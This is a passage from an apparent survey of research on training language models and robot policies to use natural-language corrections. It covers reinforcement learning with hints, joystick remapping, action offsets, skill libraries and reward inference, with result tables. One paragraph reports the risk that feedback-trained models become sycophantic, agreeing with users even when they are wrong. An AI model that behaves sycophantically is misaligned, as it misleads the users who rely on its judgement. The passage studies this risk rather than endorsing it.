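The results also depend on who does the teaching. Liang and colleagues labeled the sessions of roughly the most successful quarter of users and told the model to respond as if every user were one of them. Without this label, success on new tasks fell by 10.5 points. Training only on the top users' sessions was even worse, probably because those users had covered just 11 of the training tasks. A second round of data collection and training didn't improve the results further, so it isn't clear that an agent can keep getting better at taking corrections in this way.

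### Training language models to use corrections

Language models don't always act on the corrections they read. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gets a mathematics problem wrong and a teacher points to the faulty step. The model defends its answer and repeats it. After a second, more detailed hint, it repeats the answer again without any visible reasoning. The researchers call this a possible lack of "in-context plasticity", meaning that new information in the conversation doesn't change what the model does.

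The RL2F method turns ordinary problems with checkable answers into conversations between a student model and a teacher model. The student answers, and a program checks the answer. If it is wrong, the teacher gives a hint and the student tries again. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer before the turns run out and 0 otherwise. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it also receives the solution or the results of software tests. The teacher must not reveal the answer, and automatic checks suggested that it revealed the answer in only 0.3% of cases.

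RL2F and GPL both train a model on many tasks so that it can use corrections on new ones. But GPL needs an expert to label every action, while RL2F only needs a check of whether the final answer is right. That check is enough because RL2F starts with a language model that can already interpret the words and sometimes succeeds by itself, whereas GPL's model had to learn the language from scratch.

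Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash only on mathematics, then tested it with a teacher on other subjects. They compared it with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning without hints.

| Test | Original model | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
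| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Training with hints helped on all three, though two-thirds of the total gain came from the linguistic puzzles. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also did better than both other versions on 7 of 10 interactive tasks that had no teacher, such as Wordle and solving a maze, but became worse than the original at editing code.

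Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, studied a similar method on a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. They multiplied the reward by 0.7 for each extra turn, so a correct answer is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.7 on the second and 0.49 on the third. The model therefore has a reason to use each hint quickly. Several of their findings are useful for anyone designing such training:

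- Reinforcement learning worked much better than imitating the model's own successful conversations.
- The model trained on conversations of at most four turns but kept improving for up to ten, much as GPL continued to improve beyond the five corrections it had seen in training.
- A stronger teacher gave more useful hints during testing but made little difference during training.
- Practice on mathematics helped the model use feedback on programming, and the reverse was also true.

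The training also helped when a person revealed a problem bit by bit. On mathematics problems presented this way, the model's score rose from 62.7 to 69.9, compared with 63.7 after training without conversations. But the model rarely asked questions until the researchers added examples of useful questions to its training. It then became more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification.

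*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a language model to produce responses that fit a given piece of feedback, much as an image generator learns from captioned pictures to produce a picture for a new caption. The model learns first from stored examples and then from its own new responses. The feedback describes the response the model is about to write, not an earlier attempt that it should improve.

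### How much of the improvement comes from the correction

Kim and colleagues' tests on writing showed that a model can improve on a later attempt without any critique. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this effect with 13 openly available models, each of which acted as both student and teacher. The models had no special training in using feedback. The table gives the increase in problems solved between the first attempt and the tenth, in percentage points:

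| Test | No feedback | The model's own feedback | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming contests | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Abstract grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying without feedback produced 43 to 56% of the improvement achieved with the best teacher. This comparison may still overstate the value of feedback, because the researchers chose the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

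These results make it harder to interpret the improvements from RL2F. The original Gemini model sometimes repeated its wrong answer word for word, so training it just to try something different would increase its score over several attempts, even if it ignored the content of the hints. The RL2F comparison in the table can't rule this out, because every version of the model received hints. Testing the trained model with no hints, or with hints for a different problem, would show how much of the improvement comes from using the hints and how much from trying different answers. Cook and colleagues provide some more direct evidence that the trained model uses the hints. It gave the correct answer a higher probability as the teacher's hints accumulated, while the original model showed no clear trend.

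Cupiał and colleagues also found that improvement depended more on which model received the feedback than on which one wrote it. Models with similar scores on their first attempt could differ widely in how much they improved afterwards, which supports the idea that using corrections is a separate skill worth training. The first round of feedback brought the largest gain, 31 to 58% of the total. In GPL, the first of five corrections similarly accounted for 52% of the improvement in the rooms task and 60% in block-pushing.

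Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques can learn to follow them indiscriminately. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In their experiments the teacher had the correct solution, so the student had little reason to learn when to disagree.

Klissarov and colleagues also leave open how a model could keep what it learns in a conversation. GPL doesn't solve this either, since it needs the old corrections in its input each time it repeats a task. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* addresses the problem by training the model jointly on its attempts with and without feedback, so that it gets better at using feedback and learns to apply it without being told.

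## Changing the agent's next actions with words

A policy that takes corrections as input needs a lot of training before a sentence can affect its actions. But many robots run policies that were never trained on corrections, and someone who sees an arm heading for a glass bowl wants it to change course immediately. A system can redirect the robot by replacing the agent's action, changing what a joystick controls or adding an offset to each movement. These changes often last only for the current attempt, so researchers have also looked for ways to keep them.

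### Advice that overrides the agent

The simplest approach is for the agent to do what the person says for a while. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, tried this in a grid game where the agent must find an injured person and bring him to an exit while avoiding radiation. The agent normally chooses actions by reinforcement learning. When a teacher says "right", it moves right for a fixed number of steps and then returns to its own choices. Krening and Feigh compare the advice to a push, and friction to whatever makes the advice wear off.

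The agent also stores the advice it followed in each state and follows it again if it returns to that state. New advice for a state replaces the old. When each piece of advice lasted five steps, "down" followed by "right" was enough for the agent to finish the game in 10 steps from its first attempt.

Advice that lasts longer also gets applied in states where it is wrong. With a simulated teacher that gave advice at random moments, the agent kept walking into walls. A person would notice this and say something. In a study, 24 people each trained this agent with directions and another with praise and criticism. They gave both agents a similar number of comments, but the one that took directions needed less training time, earned more reward and was less frustrating to teach.

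Participants used only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and each word matched one of the agent's actions. A robot arm has no single action that matches "tilt down a little bit", so a system for robots has to translate the phrase into a movement.

### Changing what a joystick controls

Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, leave part of that job to the person. In their system, LILAC, a person moves a robot arm with a joystick and speaks to change what the joystick does. The joystick gives only two numbers, one for each axis, while the robot's hand needs six, three for changes in position and three for changes in angle. LILAC converts one to the other with a matrix:

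a = B(s, u) z

Here z is the joystick's position, a is the resulting movement, s is the state and u is the latest sentence. B has two columns, each containing the six-number movement that one joystick axis produces. A neural network recalculates B as the state or the sentence changes.

Suppose the person begins with "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf". Pressing down on the joystick brings the hand to the book. Later, pressing up and left carries the book to the shelf. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, neither joystick axis may be able to straighten it. The person says "tilt down a little bit", the network produces a new B, and pressing left now tilts the hand. Once the book is level, the person can press a button to cancel the correction and restore the earlier controls.

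The training data contain sentences and recorded arm movements but no joystick positions. During training, a second network therefore compresses each recorded movement into two numbers, which LILAC multiplies by B to reconstruct the movement. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Because each movement is reduced to two numbers, B has to capture the two kinds of movement that matter most for that sentence in that state.

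Some corrections depend on the scene and others don't. "Towards the blue marker" is useless to a network that can't tell where the marker is, but "tilt down" means the same thing wherever the objects are. LILAC uses a gate, α, to separate the two:

h = α h_state + (1 − α) b

The vector h_state describes the robot and the objects, and b is a learned vector that is the same in every state. The network uses the scene when α is 1 and ignores it when α is 0. The language model GPT-3 sets α, given a few examples. Counting the objects named in a sentence wouldn't be enough to set α, because "no, the blue!" refers to an object without naming it.

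The gate is meant to reduce the amount of training data needed. Without it, the network would need examples of "to the left" in several scenes to learn that the objects are irrelevant. Cui and colleagues say that one example is enough with the gate. They trained LILAC on 50 demonstrations of complete tasks and a set of corrections that took less than two hours to record.

Twelve university students then tried LILAC and two alternatives: a robot that acted alone after one instruction, and a joystick system that accepted only one instruction per task. LILAC did significantly better than both at grasping objects, moving them and completing tasks, and participants significantly preferred it on six of seven survey measures. But the study didn't test a version of LILAC that took corrections without the gate, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

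Some participants soon gave up on the controls from the original instruction and did most of the task through corrections, moving one axis at a time. LILAC then becomes little more than an ordinary joystick with a spoken mode switch. It also processes each sentence separately, so it can't follow corrections like "no, the other way" or "undo that". Participants also used "rotate" and "tilt" differently, some from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

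### Which failures a sentence can reach

LILAC needs a person at the joystick throughout. Kwon and colleagues instead studied VLA policies that act alone, and asked which failures a person could fix with one sentence, without changing the policy's weights.

They took two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that had trained on the same 40 simulated household tasks, and ran them on 90 others with 74 different instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60. One person watched the failures and assigned each failing instruction to one of four categories:

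| Failure | What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | The policy misreads a spatial description. Told to take "the middle bowl" in a row, it takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | It picks the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
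| Multi-step planning | It completes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

The two policies have very similar profiles, but they shared training tasks and one annotator labelled both. The percentages are shares of instructions, not attempts. Counted by attempts, execution misalignment accounted for 64 of π0.5's 328 failures, about a fifth.

Kwon and colleagues' method, CORRECTVLA, turns a sentence into a small adjustment to the robot's movements. This can make a grasp two centimetres deeper, but it can't convey to the policy that "middle" refers to the table or that a second object still needs moving. Kwon and colleagues therefore consider only execution misalignment correctable.

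This limit comes from the push, not from language in general. A policy trained to read corrections might follow a clear one such as "Take the other bowl." Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can change the target or the plan in systems built to learn from them. They wrote simulated corrections only for execution misalignment, so their evidence that a push can't fix the other failures is mostly the argument above, plus two tasks on a real robot.

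CORRECTVLA also requires the policy to make a similar mistake at a similar time in every attempt, because the method reuses one correction for all of them. The person must also be able to judge the direction, size and timing of the mistake from a video.

### From "move down more" to a bias

At each step, the policy produces seven numbers: three for position (x, y and z), three for rotation and one for the gripper. CORRECTVLA adds a bias δ to them:

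corrected action = policy's action + δ

To calculate δ for "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", GPT-5 mini first breaks the sentence into four parts:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | z | Vertical movement |
| Sign | −1 | Down |
| Size | more | Between 0.5 and 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows |
| Time window | 1.0 to 2.0 s | When the bias applies |

"Slightly" would mean 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step, and "much" 0.8 to 1.0. Kwon and colleagues set these ranges after a few trials in simulation. GPT-5 mini picks a number within the range, such as 0.6, and the negative sign makes the weight w −0.6.

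The bias then rises and falls over the time window, which avoids a sudden jerk:

δ_z(t) = w φ(t)

The function φ is 0 at 1.0 seconds, rises to 1 and returns to 0 at 2.0 seconds. If it peaks halfway, the bias is −0.3 at 1.25 seconds, −0.6 at 1.5 seconds and −0.3 at 1.75 seconds. If the policy's vertical action at 1.5 seconds is −0.2, the robot receives −0.8 and moves down faster. The other six numbers in the action don't change. A sentence with several parts produces several biases, and those on the same dimension add up.

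After the window closes, the policy continues alone from wherever the robot is, so the push only needs to move the robot to a position where the policy can finish the task. In one simulated task, π0.5 had to put a black bowl in a top drawer and got stuck at the drawer until time ran out after 13.3 seconds. Pushing the arm down during the first half second was enough for π0.5 to complete the task.

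A different kind of system could use the same four parts. Kwon and colleagues mention QuickLAP, which turns a similar breakdown of a sentence into reward weights.

### What the corrections fixed and broke

The results below are for π0.5. In simulation, CORRECTVLA replayed a correction only after a failed attempt, but on the real robot it used the correction in every attempt.

| Test | Without correction | With correction |
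|---|---|---|
| Simulation, training tasks | 93.1% | 96.3% (65 of 139 failures recovered) |
| Simulation, new tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% (33 of 328 failures recovered) |
| Real robot, pick-and-place with the same object, each of two conditions | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Real robot, pick-and-place with a new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Real robot, folding a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Real robot, stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

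On new tasks, corrections recovered 33 failures, a tenth of the total but about half of those caused by execution misalignment. Kwon and colleagues used corrections for just four instructions. Corrections worked best when a task failed the same way every time. They recovered 9 of 10 failures in the black bowl task but did worst on closing a drawer, which failed differently in each attempt.

The simulation results leave out the harm a correction can do, because CORRECTVLA never applied one to an attempt that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues give a formula for the full effect on the success rate:

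gain = pρ − (1 − p)β

If a policy fails at rate p without a correction, and the correction recovers a share ρ of the failures but breaks a share β of the successes, the success rate changes by pρ − (1 − p)β. All three rates were measured for one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing it. The policy succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts without the correction. Replaying the correction in all 50 attempts recovered 5 of the 9 failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes. The change was 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%.

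This kind of correction is therefore worth replaying automatically only when the policy usually fails. For a policy that usually succeeds, something has to detect the failure first, and the robot has to be able to start again. Other researchers train steering systems that output nothing when their confidence is low.

The simulation also didn't compare corrections with plain retries. A retry sometimes succeeds by chance, especially on tasks the policy usually completes, so some of the 65 recoveries on training tasks may have happened without the correction. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, plain retries rescued more failures than corrections did for most policies. The missing comparison matters less for tasks that fail the same way every time.

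The real-robot results are stronger because they account for any successful attempts that the correction might have turned into failures. Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base, which made it miss its grasps consistently. One sentence for each failing run of 10 attempts fixed every miss with the familiar object. But moving the base shifts everything by a fixed amount, so a constant offset or a recalibration might have worked just as well. They list the lack of a comparison with a constant offset as a limitation.

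By contrast, the corrections that GPT-5 mini wrote itself recovered no failures in up to 10 attempts. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the value of a correction comes from the person's sense of size and timing. The result is surprising, since some failures might have disappeared by chance over 10 attempts. The model's corrections may have pushed the robot further off course.

The study compared one small model, given a simple prompt, with the researchers themselves. The researchers wrote all the human corrections, revised those that didn't work and had chosen what "more" meant in the robot's units. An ordinary user might judge distances less well. The study shows that a well-chosen sentence can fix these failures, but not how often a typical person would write one.

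### Retraining the part that gives instructions

A replayed bias applies only to one task. One way to keep a correction for longer is to split the agent into a high-level policy that produces short instructions and a low-level policy that carries them out. A person's correction then has the same form as the high-level policy's output, so it can be a training example without conversion.

Shi, Hu and colleagues built such a system for a two-armed robot in *Yell At Your Robot* (2024). Every four seconds, the high-level policy uses recent camera images to choose a sentence such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns the sentence and the current images into joint movements. If the robot misses the sponge, a person can say "stop" and then "move to the left". Each instruction temporarily replaces the high-level policy's choice, and the low-level policy follows it immediately.

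The system saves the person's sentence with the images from that moment and the two seconds before, to allow for reaction time. The high-level policy later trains on these examples together with its original data, while the low-level policy stays frozen. This is a version of DAgger, the method Co-Reyes and colleagues used, except that the expert's labels are sentences instead of movements.

The table shows how much success rates rose at the different stages of each task, in percentage points. Each test had 20 trials.

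| Task | While a person gave corrections | After retraining, without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a small bag | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Filling a bag with trail mix | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Retraining preserved much of the benefit, even though the corrections increased the number of instructions in the data by only 4 to 11%. Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely produced instructions for fixing a mistake. Afterwards, it produced instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp.

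But the low-level policy must already be able to carry out a correction. For bag packing, Shi and colleagues collected 1,170 demonstrations with more than 1,000 different commands. They also watched early versions of the robot fail, noted the corrections they wished they could give and recorded demonstrations of them. The robot remained far from perfect even with a person correcting it, so they conclude that further progress depends on a better low-level policy. CoachSI's corrections play a similar role by naming a kitchen robot's next unfinished subgoal.

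*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses smaller instructions. The model reads a task such as "close the pistachio jar", predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the exact movement from the task, the image and the phrase. A program created the training phrases from recordings of the robot's movements. It identified the main directions of motion at each moment and combined them into more than 2,500 phrases, so nobody had to label the data by hand.

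In RT-H, the same phrase can produce different movements. "Move arm left" placed a packet precisely above a bowl in one task and fitted a lid onto a jar in another. A person correcting the robot can therefore leave the details to the model, which is not possible with CORRECTVLA's fixed push. But RT-H's vocabulary covers only the robot's movements, so it has no equivalent of "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which Shi and colleagues' users could say.

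Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful attempts with corrections for each of eight tasks and retrained their model only to predict phrases. This raised the average success rate from 40% to 63%. For comparison, they collected the same number of attempts in which people took over from an older model, RT-2, by remote control. Training RT-2 on these lowered its success rate from 25% to 13%.

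They suggest that remote control produces movements unlike those in the original training data, whereas a corrected phrase leads to movements the model already makes. Another result partly supports this. When they also trained RT-H on the movements it had made during corrections, it improved by 9 points instead of 23, perhaps because some of those movements were poor and the model learned to repeat them. With 80 trials per model, the 23-point improvement is fairly convincing, but the 12-point drop for RT-2 is close to what chance could produce. They did only one round of corrections.

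Retraining on phrases can introduce new errors. On one task, RT-H usually grasped an oatmeal packet and then got stuck repeating "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common among the corrections. The cause was easy to find because anyone could read the phrases the model was predicting.

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes OLAF, which changes the movement policy itself. After a comment such as "You should move closer to the cup", a language model helps convert the words into new training data for the policy. OLAF therefore needs no separate layer of instructions, but the language model has to choose suitable movements.

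### Storing corrections as program code

If the policy is a program, a language model can rewrite it after a correction. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* describes ARCHITECT, in which Claude Opus 4.6 writes code that calls tools for finding objects, planning grasps and moving the arm. When an attempt fails, the model receives the person's correction and a record of what each part of the program did. It uses the record to find the faulty step, rewrites the program and saves the lesson in a library of skills. It reads the whole library before writing any later program.

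For example, one person told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf", and not to let go while the box was too high. The model turned this into a general skill for placing any object on any surface:

1. Move the object to a point near the surface.
2. Lower it by up to 25 centimetres, stopping when the arm feels a force of about 5 newtons.
3. Open the gripper.
4. Move the arm away.

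The skill also contains the reasons for these steps, such as the risk of dropping the object. The correction mentioned no force or distance, so the model had to supply both. Because a program can change its target or add a step, this method can correct failures that a push can't.

The researchers tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks with a real robot, with 10 trials for each. An expert first corrected it in up to five practice attempts per task. These are the total numbers of successes:

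| System | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|
| ARCHITECT with human corrections | 65 |
| ARCHITECT with a model's corrections | 30 |
| π0.5 | 29 |
| Code as Policies, which writes a program without corrections | 14 |

The comparison with π0.5 isn't entirely fair, because π0.5 got no help with these tasks. Comparing human and model corrections is more informative. The two did equally well at putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket, but the model's corrections led to no successes on three harder tasks. People could see, for instance, that the gripper had released an object too far above a surface because of a faulty depth measurement. The test didn't include ARCHITECT without corrections, so it doesn't show whether the model's corrections helped.

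In a smaller study, six people taught ARCHITECT to place a cup upright on a table, and the researchers then tested it on placing a pasta box upright on a shelf. On the second task, it needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library and 0.83 with the skills from the first task. Without corrections, it succeeded for four of the six participants when it had those skills and for none when it didn't.

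All three participants who had given at least two corrections on the first task succeeded on the second without further help, compared with one of the three who had given only one. If an unreliable grasp happens to work, nobody corrects it, and the library has no lesson for the next time it fails. The evidence is limited, with only six people and two similar tasks. Reading the whole library before every program may also become harder as the library grows, but the study was too short to test this.

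### Learning when a correction applies again

CORRECTVLA applies its bias at a fixed time, whether or not the robot needs it. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn when a correction is relevant. A person takes control of the robot when it is about to fail, shows it what to do and describes the reason, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The system uses both the movements and the words because the words indicate which part of the movements mattered, and the movements supply the geometry that the words leave out.

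A vision-language model converts this information into a cost, which is a score for how undesirable a situation is:

C = C_gate × (C_correction + λ C_task)

C_gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. In the mug example, it could become 1 when the mug is near the plate, and C_correction would then increase as the mug tilts. C_task penalises actions that stop the robot from making progress, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The system calculates the three C terms from the 3D positions of the relevant objects, so the same cost function can work in a different kitchen.

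Several explanations could fit one correction, so the system tests each proposed cost against the recording. The cost should be higher just before the person took over than while they were in control. The gate must also open before the takeover, and the score must rise above a threshold. The threshold is easy to exceed because it is the lowest score recorded in that period while the gate was open. If a cost fails, the model revises it.

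In later situations where the score exceeds the threshold, the frozen VLA policy proposes several short action sequences. The system predicts how each would move the objects and chooses the one with the lowest cost. When the score is below the threshold, the policy acts as usual.

On three real tasks, with three to six corrections for each, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a policy retrained on at least as many takeovers by people. Retraining helped when the robot started from the same position as in the corrections, but not when the objects or the kitchen changed. Bahety and colleagues also tested their own version of OLAF, which generally did worse than retraining on takeovers because the movements its model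 chose were often inaccurate.

In another test, the system learned from a single correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in 10 new scenes, and the system prevented a collision every time. Because every trial involved an imminent collision, the test doesn't show how often the gate would open when nothing was wrong.

The simulated results may also overstate how well the system would work on a real robot, since it predicted the effects of each action using the simulator's own physics, and a real robot has to rely on a rougher prediction. The system can only choose among the actions available to it, so it can't recover if none of them would work. It also can't represent contact forces, so it couldn't learn "grip it more gently" from a correction. The experiments always combined the description with a takeover, so they don't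 measure how much the words added to the person's movements.

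## Turning corrections into rewards

A correction that moves a robot's arm helps with one attempt. If a system translates the correction into a reward, the agent can also use it in situations nobody has commented on. If someone tells a self-driving car to "stay away from the cones", for example, changing the steering angle gets the car past those cones. A reward that rises with distance from cones also changes the route the car plans on another road, and the car can practise with it in a simulator without anyone present.

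The simplest reward of this kind is a weighted sum:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each feature φ measures something about a trajectory, such as how far the car stays from cones or how well it keeps to its lane. Each weight w represents how much its feature matters to the teacher. The agent doesn't know the weights, so it treats every remark as evidence about them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behavior, and the methods below infer one from sentences in much the same way.

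### Praise, commands and descriptions as evidence

In Sumers and colleagues' shape-collecting game, the unknown weights are the values of each kind of shape. Only the teacher could see these values. Their method turns each remark into a sentiment ζ (a positive or negative number) and a vector f that records what the remark is about.

| Form of feedback | Example | Sentiment ζ | What f counts |
|---|---|---|---|
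| Praise or blame | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | The objects the robot just collected |
| Command in retrospect | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The objects in the top left corner |
| Description | "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | Yellow objects |

A classifier trained on 685 labelled remarks identifies the form. Simple search patterns find the names of colours, shapes and corners, and a standard sentiment tool supplies the number. The method then rescales f so that its entries add up to 1, and assumes that:

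ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

The teacher's tone reflects the average value of whatever the remark is about. The learner starts with a rough guess at the weights and uses Bayesian linear regression to update it after every remark.

For example, suppose there are only two features, pink squares and yellow circles. The learner begins with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25 for each weight, and the noise has a variance of 0.5, as in the study. The robot collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes, "Keep it up excellent." So f is (0.75, 0.25) and ζ is 17. For a first remark, the new estimate of each weight is:

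wᵢ = 25 fᵢ ζ / (25(f₁² + f₂²) + 0.5)

The denominator is 16.125. This gives 19.8 for pink squares and 6.6 for yellow circles, so the yellow circle gets some credit only because it is present.

The teacher then adds, "I think Yellow is bad." The estimate for yellow falls to −15.5, and the estimate for pink rises to 26.9 even though the remark didn't mention pink. If yellow circles are bad, the pink squares must have earned the earlier praise. The learner can work this out because it also keeps track of how its uncertainty about one weight depends on the other. (Real values in the game ran from −10 to 10. Estimates outside that range do no harm, because the robot's choices depend only on their signs and relative sizes.)

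### What happened with human teachers

Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The literal learner works as described above. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher names something without judging it, as in "pink circles", the learner treats this as approval. It also lowers its estimate for every feature the teacher didn't mention. The third learner is a small neural network, trained on 388 rounds of the original game between people, that predicts the weights directly from the words and the objects collected.

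The researchers then recruited 148 people to teach these learners, one each, for 10 rounds. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Another person, in the original game | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did significantly better than the literal one and almost as well as human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The pragmatic learner's second assumption suits this game, where teachers tend to name the most valuable objects, but it would be risky for a robot whose teacher mentions only one of several faults.

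In a separate test, the researchers gave the learners only one form of feedback at a time. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with praise and blame, and 31.7 with commands in retrospect, the form closest to a correction. Commands probably helped least because each corner contained five objects, and a learner told "top left would have been better" can't tell which of them made it better. A description such as "pink squares are good" also applies in every later round, while a command refers to one layout.

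More worryingly, the neural network mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. An agent that misses the "bad" in "yellow is bad" could seek out what its teacher wants it to avoid.

### Labels on individual states

A single sentiment can't represent "the start is good, but the end is bad". The literal learner would split this remark at the comma but apply both judgements to the whole trajectory, where they would largely cancel out. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, instead use a language model to work out which states a remark refers to. Their method has four steps:

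1. The agent makes an attempt, and a person comments on it in free text.
2. The language model receives the comment, the list of states the agent visited and, in some tasks, the positions of landmarks such as a clock or a sofa.
3. It decides what kind of comment this is, then lists the states concerned and labels each one 1 for good or 0 for bad.
4. These labels train a reward model, and the agent trains or plans with that model until the next comment.

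In a small grid, the reward model can be a table with one entry per square. Each entry starts as a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 0.5, which gives the square an expected reward of 0.5. One good label raises the first parameter to 1.5 and the expected reward to 0.75, while one bad label instead lowers it to 0.25. For larger problems, a neural network learns to predict the labels.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues ran their main experiment on a grid of 5 by 10 squares. Participants could see a grey path to a star, and the agent had to learn to follow it in 10 steps. The 26 participants gave 772 pieces of feedback, with four interactions allowed per run. Each participant wrote comments for the language model in one part of the study and, in the other, gave either an overall verdict, such as "it is horrible", or preference labels for pairs of paths.

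| Feedback | Runs that ended with a perfect path |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 0% |
| Preference labels | 0% |
| Free text, no writing instructions | 0% |
| Free text, with writing instructions | 25.5% |
| True reward for every state visited (simulated) | 25.0% |

With instructions, the first comment reduced the number of wrong steps by 42%, more than the true reward did at that stage. The true reward covers only squares the agent has visited, but a comment such as "go above the clock" can direct it to one it hasn't tried. After four comments, the agent made about a third as many errors as at the start, significantly fewer than with preference labels (p = 0.002).

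The benefit depended on instructing people to describe positions and to avoid comparing attempts or giving directions such as "turn right later". Without these instructions, free text did no better than preference labels (p = 0.55), because people wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", and the language model had no information about where the path or the star was. The instructions rule out many of the most natural corrections, including "move a little left". Martín-Urcelay and colleagues say that their method could also label actions, but they didn't test this.

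The comparison with preference labels also counts interactions rather than effort. Comments averaged about 17 words, while a preference takes one keystroke. Four preferences carry at most four bits of information, so it isn't surprising that they failed to identify a 10-step path.

The other two tasks allowed 10 comments each, and one of the researchers wrote them. In the first, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach a ball. The arm practised for tens of thousands of attempts using the reward model, and its reward rose by 40%. With 10 preference labels, the arm at first kept repeating a fully bent position. In the second, the agent had to make an orange X on the front of a Rubik's cube. It succeeded with comments but made no real progress with preference labels. With a hand-written reward for each correct square, it got stuck with three of the five squares orange.

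The cube result is weaker evidence about corrections because all 10 comments stated the goal outright, for example "The goal is to have an orange X". The comparison would have been fairer if the agent trained on preferences had received the same information.

### A preference along a named feature

A person who tells a robot "slower than that" implies that a slower version of the same trajectory would be better, but doesn't specify how fast the robot should move. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, treat such a remark as a preference for an imaginary trajectory that differs in the way the person asked for over the one the person saw.

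Their system first learns what "slower" means for a trajectory. They collect pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence that describes a difference between them. One network turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and a language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ. Training makes ψ point in the same direction as the change in φ from the first trajectory to the second. At this stage, a sentence such as "Move faster" means only that the second trajectory is faster, not that anyone prefers it.

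When a person later watches a trajectory and comments on it, φ + ψ represents the improved version. The system trains a reward model r to prefer this version, using the standard formula for preferences:

P(improved version is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(φ) − r(φ + ψ)))

The system also infers that, because the person chose to mention speed rather than height or distance from the stove, a slower trajectory is probably a bigger improvement than a higher one. It compares the imaginary slower trajectory with ones based on remarks the person didn't make. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone. But the second kind assumes that people mention the most important fault, and they may just mention the most obvious one.

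Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, which can in principle learn that a medium speed is best. If r were instead a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, then r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) would equal the same weighted sum of the numbers in ψ, regardless of the original trajectory. "Slower" would then mean that slower is always better, and a person who said "slower" about a fast attempt and "faster" about a slow one would seem to contradict themselves.

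Ten people tried the method on a real robot that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and 20 preference labels, and half of them gave the remarks first. The language method scored 23.9% higher on average in their survey answers. It also took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, probably because people had to watch one trajectory instead of two. Nine people found the language method time-efficient, compared with one for preference labels, but eight found the labels convenient, compared with six for the language method. The robot could only choose from 32 recorded trajectories, so the study shows that the method can select a behavior people like, but not that an agent could learn a new behavior from the reward.

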